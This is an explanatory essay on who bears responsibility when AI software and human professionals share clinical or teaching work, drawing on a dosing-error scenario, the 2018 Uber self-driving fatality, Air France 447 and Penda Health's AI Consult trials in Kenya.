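# Who is responsible when an AI and a person jointly care for a patient or teach a child

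## What responsibility means when software shares the work

Hospitals, clinics and schools increasingly use artificial intelligence for part of their work. Software suggests a diagnosis, drafts a reply to a pupil or renews a prescription, and a clinician, tutor, teacher or caseworker supervises it. When this joint work harms someone, people ask who is responsible, and "responsible" can mean several things.

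In an invented case, a four-year-old boy comes to a clinic with seizures. An AI system reads his record and drafts a prescription. The record gives his weight as 35, meaning pounds, but the software treats it as kilograms, so the dose is more than twice what it should be. The clinician has eleven patients waiting. She sees a familiar drug and a plausible dose and approves the draft, and the boy spends two nights in hospital.

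In one sense the clinician is responsible because prescribing was her job. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, call this role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position, such as a teacher's duty to keep pupils safe while they learn. Others had such duties too. The developer, the company that built the software, should have made it handle units properly, and the deployer, in this case the clinic, should have tested it before using it.

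The clinician is morally to blame only if she did wrong without a good excuse, and it is debatable whether a full waiting room and an unlabelled number excuse her. Either way, she owes the boy's parents an explanation. Accountability, the duty to explain and answer for what one did, applies even to people who are not to blame. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, can fall on a clinic whose managers never saw the prescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often treat liability as the whole of responsibility and so lose sight of the duty to explain.

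*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of accountability: the explanations people owe each other, and those a public body owes citizens. When the software belongs to a state school or a child-protection office, the official who uses it therefore has to answer to the public as well as to the family.

### Control and knowledge

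Many philosophers hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if she had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the usual qualifications that a person can't use lost control as an excuse if she was reckless, or ignorance if she was negligent.

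Habli and colleagues use the example of AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software takes 48 items from a patient's electronic record and, for each four-hour window, recommends how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. When the paper was written, the developers had tested it only on past records. A doctor knowingly makes the final decision and controls it, but she has neither control over nor knowledge of the steps that led to the recommendation. The record doesn't include the fluid a patient loses through skin and breath, so the software may recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. It may also give weight to a wildly unusual blood result that a doctor would attribute to a bad sample. Its model uses only the patient's present state,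 so it can recommend an abrupt change of dose that goes against normal practice.

The software adds little if the doctor works out the dose herself, but if she accepts its recommendation without doing so, she gives up much of the control and knowledge on which blame depends. This problem is probably worse in sepsis than in the boy's case. Anyone can weigh a child, but doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and drugs in sepsis, so the supervising doctor has no agreed answer to compare with the software's.

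The other parties are not much better placed to be held responsible. Developers choose the data and the design, but they never meet the patient and cannot specify in advance everything a good doctor considers. Safety engineers have to show that a system is acceptably safe before release, but the way the clinic works changes once staff get used to the software. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for responsibility.

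The political theorist Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive who pleads ignorance of a particular mistake can still be responsible for it if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A company that sells dosing software for children and a clinic that buys it should both expect that someone will eventually enter a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

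### A gap, or too many hands

There may be some harms that nobody should have expected. Matthias named this possibility in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user because it lists what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this arrangement because it changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns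 that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the robot to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Matthias rejects the obvious remedy, which is to have an expert check everything the machine does. In a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, he points out that the software exists for places without a senior pathologist, and argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This overstates the problem, since checking a draft can take less time than writing one, and a hospital may want software that notices what a tired expert misses. But the problem is real, because every minute of checking reduces the saving that justified buying the software.

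His argument also relies on machines that learn in use, but a dosing program does not learn in use if its developer fixes its settings before release. Even so, the developer and the clinician may both be unable to tell why it produced a given figure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations could produce gaps in blame long before machine learning.

The problem of many hands, which Thompson described in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, is that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish this problem, where somebody is responsible but it is hard to find out who and for how much, from a true responsibility gap, where nobody is. Their example of many hands is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987,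 killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights to warn the captain.

As with the ferry, several people contributed to the boy's overdose. Someone designed a weight field without a unit, someone else connected the software to the clinic's records, a manager decided how many patients to book, and the clinician clicked. She is the easiest to identify, and she may end up as what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, install or use medical AI, and found that responsibility kept shifting between them. Developers describe their product as merely a tool,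 deployers point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians carry the legal risk whatever they do. The sample is small and was partly recruited by referral, so it cannot show how common this is. Thompson proposes naming particular overseers beforehand, with enough independence and inside knowledge to watch for faults in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows who is answerable if that duty is neglected.

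Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility, in the sense of having to answer for harm, rather than a gap. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, whether or not she was at fault. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the death was mere misfortune and no concern of his, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener infers that the driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. By the same test, the clinician, the engineers, the testers and the clinic's managers must all answer for the overdose. A small causal part may weaken the obligation to answer, but it does not remove it.

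Kiener acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive, and most philosophers do not accept that people can be morally responsible in this way without some flaw in their judgment. A bigger reservation is that he and Matthias are largely discussing different things, since Matthias is worried about blame and Kiener's abundance consists of people who owe explanations. Both could be right about the same accident, because the boy's parents might hear six sincere explanations and still find nobody at fault.

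Lauwaert and Oimann challenge the gap in blame with the case of a driver with epilepsy who knows he may have a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the wheel at that moment, but he can be blamed because he chose to run the risk. They argue that the same is true of anyone who uses an AI system knowing the kinds of accident it can cause. They concede that harm of an unforeseeable kind could still leave a gap. That exception is probably small in medicine and teaching, since wrong doses and missed tumours are familiar kinds of harm even when nobody could have predicted when they would happen. But foreseeing a risk does not make it wrong to run it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that some of these harms are blameless, and that attention should go to whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

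### Patients and children

Patients and minors are vulnerable in the sense that they depend on other people's judgment and cannot easily check it or protect their own interests. The boy cannot notice that his dose is wrong, and his parents probably cannot either. Ordinary customers catch many of a product's errors themselves, as a driver usually does when his navigation system sends him the wrong way. When software helps care for a patient or teach a child, the professional's check may be the only one.

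Consent also shifts less of the risk to a patient who is frightened or very young. An adult who understands a treatment and agrees to it accepts some of its risks, but a frightened patient may agree to whatever the clinician proposes, and a four-year-old cannot give valid consent. A parent consents for the child, perhaps by signing a form that mentions software in one line, and the child takes the medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), a review of consent to surgery, states that AI does not change the clinician's duty to explain risks and alternatives. It also recommends that patients be able to identify the clinician and the institution responsible for the information used in their care. When the patient is a child, the parents would need to be able to identify them.

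Professionals owe more than a stranger does. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, starts from the clinician's duty of care and duty to pursue the patient's best interest, within limits. These duties define the doctor-patient relationship, so a doctor who misses a cancer has to explain herself whether or not she was negligent. Negligence law covers the narrower question of whether she met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done. She also cannot pass the duty to the software. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that a clinician's accountability cannot move to a system with no capacity for ethical judgment.

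The duty of a doctor who uses such a system is harder to specify. She might argue that the software diagnoses better than she does, so relying on it served the patient. Giubilini cites an objection from Lang and colleagues that this argument assumes the accepted standard is good enough. Patients may be owed more than the better of two imperfect diagnoses, such as a longer appointment. The objection has some force in the boy's case, because software that gets more doses right than a hurried clinician may still be a poor substitute for a clinician with time to weigh him.

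### Who acts and who checks

Whether a professional can meet her duty depends a good deal on what the arrangement lets her see and change. In the lightest arrangement, she does the work and the software warns her of possible mistakes, as a system in Kenyan clinics does. She would write the boy's prescription herself, and a warning would appear if the dose looked high. She keeps almost all her control, but she may stop reading warnings after too many that did not matter, which clinicians call alert fatigue. She may also take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

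Elsewhere the software drafts and a human approves, as in the overdose, or when a tutor reads a machine-written message before a pupil does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to grade such arrangements by how far the human can affect the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine hands over to the person for one real decision at the end. In involved interaction, the two go back and forth throughout. A clinician who can only approve or reject is at the bottom of this scale, where fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong) are most likely to undermine her judgment. More interaction exposes more of what went into the answer, but makes it harder to tell afterwards whose contribution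 went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their argument is theoretical, so the size of the trade-off in a working clinic is unknown.

Software can also select which cases a person examines, as in some breast screening. A radiologist may then read every image she receives correctly but cannot catch errors in the images she never receives. In other arrangements, the software acts alone unless it refers a case to a person, as an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah does. Such autonomy is recent. Nearly all the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed between August and December 2025 said that clinical systems still needed human oversight, and one put the systems' autonomy at zero per cent.

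Three verbs describe how a case or a doubt reaches the human. To flag is to point out a possible problem while the human keeps the case: 35 kilograms is a great deal for a four-year-old, and a line on the screen could have told the clinician so. To escalate is to pass a case that the software would otherwise handle to a human with the authority to decide it, as when a renewal system stops and sends the file to a doctor. To defer is to leave a decision to a human, for example by calculating no doses for young children at all. (People also speak of doctors who defer to a machine, which is the reverse.)

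Who can be to blame depends partly on whether the clinician received the case. A clinician who read a flag and dismissed it can hardly plead ignorance. If the system never passed the case to a doctor, the doctor can plead ignorance, and the parents' questions go to whoever decided what the system should escalate. That decision was probably made months earlier, with no particular child in mind. Escalation also involves a handoff, in which control passes from one party to another together with the information needed to use it. If the handoff comes too late, the human has the task but little of what they need to do it.

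## A test driver and a self-driving car: what happens when control returns to a person too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. A paid test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but control passed to her too late to prevent the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

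| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the object as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
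| 1.5 | Reclassifies it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

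The lack of hard braking was a design decision. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they capped automatic braking at 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity (0.71 g), although the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than the cap, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the driver take over. If braking within the cap still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The driver was therefore the main safeguard during that second, but she got no signal when it began.

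### What the driver did and what the company removed

Vasquez was not watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television programme was streaming to her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but it logged no input from her then. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her more slowly.

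About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging, which shows that she could respond to a clear request. But the alert just before the crash gave her only a fifth of a second to react.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which favored the system, but in an independent track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also stopped in time or slowed sharply.

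Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in under a year, so Uber had good reason to expect some of its drivers to stop watching the road.

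The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, and the courts and prosecutors divided responsibility differently.

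The attorney for Yavapai County took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Only she got a criminal record, though Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, according to Reuters.

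### Why people supervise automation badly

The psychologist Bainbridge described the driver's predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 35 years before the crash. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something happens that the designers could not handle. People are poorly suited to both tasks. Drawing on Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a display for rare signals, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch properly for more than about half an hour when little happens.

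Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades when people don't use it, and an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. In an emergency there is no time for that. She also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person cannot tell whether a given decision is right. The doctor checking the output of sepsis software has the same problem.

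The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when the system is reliable and failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Her complacency differs a little from automation bias, since she had stopped checking and had no machine output in front of her to accept or reject.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions with software that later failed. Volunteers whose software had made the whole decision understood the situation less well and recovered more slowly than people who had worked unaided. These effects were smaller for volunteers who had kept a share of the decision. This favours having a clinician do part of the reasoning over having her wait for problems.

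Despite these problems, a person is still needed to improvise when the designers have missed something. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat human variability as a defect to control, even though most of their own solutions would not work without it. The difficulty is giving the person enough time and information to improvise.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. Drivers who had been holding a device or looking at another task took longer. Uber's alert gave Vasquez less than a tenth of that average time.

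Designing for the average takeover time is dangerous, though, because times vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. Likewise, a clinician who opens an escalated case within a minute may need much longer to understand it.

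### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the term "crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Her claim is mainly about how the press and the public see accidents, but she thinks these perceptions also influence official reports and law.

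One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, and the operators had made things worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full even as the core lost water. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

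Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots flying an aircraft without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. French investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed his excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection.

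The cockpit's design then made recovery harder. The two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel when the other was pushing the opposite way. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was correct, brought the warning back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. Elish observes that regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handoff goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

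French courts took 17 years to decide whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found that the companies had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link to the crash. In May 2026 the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

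The court found faults that bear closely on handoffs, as set out in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus's cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure, and the court held that a general message in the first seconds would have allowed the crew to react properly. The court also found that Airbus had underestimated the danger and been slow to warn airlines, and that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and given too little weight to their reports of similar incidents. It rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. Airbus has announced an appeal to France's highest court for such cases (*AF447 Flight*, 2026), so the ruling may not stand.

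If it does, it qualifies Elish's argument without refuting it. Blame can move from the operator to the companies, but in this case that took many years and a criminal inquiry with access to the manufacturer's records. Few families harmed by a dosing program could count on that. Elish herself describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' complaints of pain.

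Vasquez is a harder case for Elish, who wrote before the NTSB's final report, because some operators really are negligent. Vasquez knew the rule against phones, could see the road and had time to act, so she meets the usual conditions for blame far better than the pilots of Flight 447 did. Elish would reply that the job itself was questionable, since people are known to be bad at stepping in at the last second. That is a good criticism of Uber, but it doesn't excuse streaming television in a moving car. If there was an injustice, it was that only Vasquez was prosecuted. Uber knew that drivers used phones, had removed the colleague who might have stopped her and relied on her attention anyway. By Thompson's test, its executives should have known that a mistake of this kind was likely.

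### What doctors pass on at the end of a shift

Hospitals hand over responsibility several times a day, when one doctor goes home and another takes over the same patients. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied whether a fixed structure makes this safer for children. Doctors in training at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada learned to organise each handover under five headings, whose initials give the programme its name, I-PASS:

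- illness severity, including whether the patient needs close watching
- a patient summary, with the course of the illness and the treatment so far
- an action list, with who must do what and when
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do about it
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back and asks questions

The hospitals also introduced a written handover document, trained the doctors, and had senior staff observe them. Researchers compared the six months before the change with the six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

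The study had no control group of hospitals that kept their old habits, so other changes over the same period could have caused some of the improvement. However, injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, which makes a general fall in harm or in reporting a less likely explanation. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. Because the hospitals changed several things at once, the study cannot show how much the five headings contributed.

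### What an AI would have to pass on

The accidents and the I-PASS headings suggest much the same list of what software should tell a professional when it hands over a patient. She first needs the patient's present state, including how urgent the case is, because the operators at Three Mile Island went wrong by inferring a state that nobody had shown them. She also needs to know what the software or anyone else has already tried. Otherwise she may repeat a dose or, like the pilots with their separate sticks, work against an action she cannot see. A tutor who takes over a lesson needs the same history, since a hint that has failed twice is unlikely to help a third time.

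Uncertainty is the information that software most easily leaves out when it hands over control. Uber's system kept changing its classification of Herzberg for four seconds, which was a sign that something was wrong, but it showed Vasquez none of these changes. The professional also needs to know what she must decide and by when. If an alarm only announces a problem, she has to use some of that time to work out what the decision is.

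In the case of the boy with seizures, an adequate handoff would fit in a few lines. He is four, and his last seizure ended an hour ago. The software has drafted a dose but has not sent it. The record gives his weight as 35 with no unit, which would be ordinary for his age in pounds but very heavy in kilograms. Someone must weigh him and set the dose before six o'clock, when it is due.

A handover also depends on whether the receiver understands it. When a doctor repeats a handover back, her colleague can hear what she has misunderstood, but a click on "accept" doesn't show whether she understood. The software could instead prompt the clinician to enter the measured weight herself. But such steps take time, and requiring them for every small doubt would soon cause alert fatigue. Uber's engineers introduced the one-second delay to deal with false alarms, which were a real problem, though the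 delay was a bad solution.

Driving is a poor guide to some aspects of care and teaching. Most decisions in these fields allow minutes or days, so a professional can examine the patient, ask a colleague or send for another test. Takeover times measured in seconds are therefore little help in judging how much notice she needs, and Bainbridge's plant operators, with their quarter of an hour, are probably a better comparison. A car can also usually reduce the danger by braking, but medicine has no such general default, since withholding a drug from a child with seizures may be as dangerous as giving too much.

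A driver who looks up can also see a pedestrian for herself, but a clinician who looks up from the screen may see a child who seems well and a dose that seems normal, and the harm from a wrong decision may not appear for weeks. She may also be supervising dozens of patients, while Vasquez had one road to watch. I-PASS is closer to the clinician's situation, but it too relies on a sender who has usually met the patient and can answer questions about what the record omits. Software that has only the record can't report that the boy looks too small to weigh 35 kilograms.

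## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: software that warns the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, and its software, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers. They train for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own for patients of every age, often with no specialist to ask. In the main trial of the software, 38 per cent of the patients were under 18.

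AI Consult only comments on the clinical officer's work, so much depends on what she does with a warning.

### What happens during a visit

The clinical officer types her notes into the electronic record as she would without the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of the record that trigger a check: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. When she clicks out of one of them after typing, the system sends what she has written so far, without the patient's name or other identifying details, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI. Standing instructions sent with the notes describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of notes that deserve each of three colours. The model returns a colour, a reason for it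 and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she may open the message |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before going on |

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician does not have to act on it and can leave her notes as they are. If she changes them, the software checks them again and may show a less serious colour.

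A clinician who fixes the problem a warning mentions may still leave something else wrong. In one published example, a mother brought in a vomiting child of two and a half. A blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. After a red warning about the anaemia, the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis. The warning did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the child's test for strep, the usual bacterial cause, was negative.

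Yellow warnings can matter too. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, was seeing a four-month-old boy for what she thought was a cold when a yellow box flagged his fast heart rate. The software would still have let her send him home, but she listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

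### From a button to a background check

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only after a clinician clicked a button and chose the kind she wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. Their interviews suggest it didn't go higher because some clinicians saw no reason to ask when a case looked familiar. That is a serious weakness, because clinicians who are confidently wrong won't request the second opinion they need.

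AI Consult's advice was also less safe than Penda had thought. Penda's staff had checked 100 answers and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in about 8 per cent of them, most often an unsuitable medicine. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. But clinicians wholly or partly adopted 58 per cent of the potentially harmful advice, and used helpful advice to reduce a risk in their own notes only 22 per cent of the time.

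Part of the explanation may be that harmful advice often agreed with the clinician. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases again, they found that many were matters of judgement and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. A clinician could follow that kind of advice without changing her plan, whereas she had to change her mind to follow helpful advice.

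Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background, and much of the work went into getting the timing right. Penda first planned for the tool to check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician leaves each part of the record.

Other changes aimed to prevent alert fatigue. In testing, clicking on a red warning triggered another check, which could produce a chain of red pop-ups while the clinician was still writing. Red warnings about gaps in the patient's history came up so often that Penda relaxed the threshold, though it kept red for missing vital signs. That rule also needed adjusting because, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the software flagged missing blood pressure readings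 for children, which Penda does not routinely take. The green tick was also a late addition, made because clinicians were waiting in case a warning appeared.

### Getting clinicians to respond

The new version went live for half of Penda's clinicians at the end of January 2025, and in the first weeks they often ignored it. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For comparison, it ran the software silently for the other half and recorded warnings they could not see. The rate in those weeks was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing the warnings made little difference at first.

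From March, managers and respected colleagues in each clinic coached clinicians and discussed cases in which a warning had improved care. Penda told each clinician her rate and how it compared with her peers'. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone for medicine, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

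The share of visits that drew a red warning at the first check also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have been learning what to write to keep the screen green. Those who ignored the most warnings slipped back towards the end, so coaching did not work for everyone.

### Fewer errors on paper

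Penda had chosen at random which clinicians in each of 15 clinics would see the warnings, and Korom and colleagues used this to compare the two groups. They give the total as 39,849 visits. (Their own breakdown adds up to 39,579, apparently because two digits changed places.)

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the history, 10 per cent fewer in choosing tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. In the first month, before the coaching, they made only about 6 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and about 4 per cent fewer treatment errors, differences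 small enough to be due to chance.

The random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the tool and the coaching together improved the records. It is weaker evidence that care improved, because the physicians saw only the notes, and software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. When two physicians reviewed notes from the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

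The colours matched the physicians' judgment only loosely. Physicians found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits where the last check of the treatment was red, and in 34 per cent where it was green. A clinician who takes green as proof that her treatment is right will be wrong about a third of the time, by the physicians' standard.

The extra checking took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered.

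### No clear difference for patients

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Between April and July 2025, they enrolled about 9,700 patients at all 16 clinics. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and each patient's group depended on who treated them. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, but two authors hold stock options in Penda.

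Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records and again preferred those from clinicians with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with the same problem, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0 per cent of the rest (94 of 4,654).

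In the raw figures, outcomes were slightly better without the tool, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in one group and 9 per cent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

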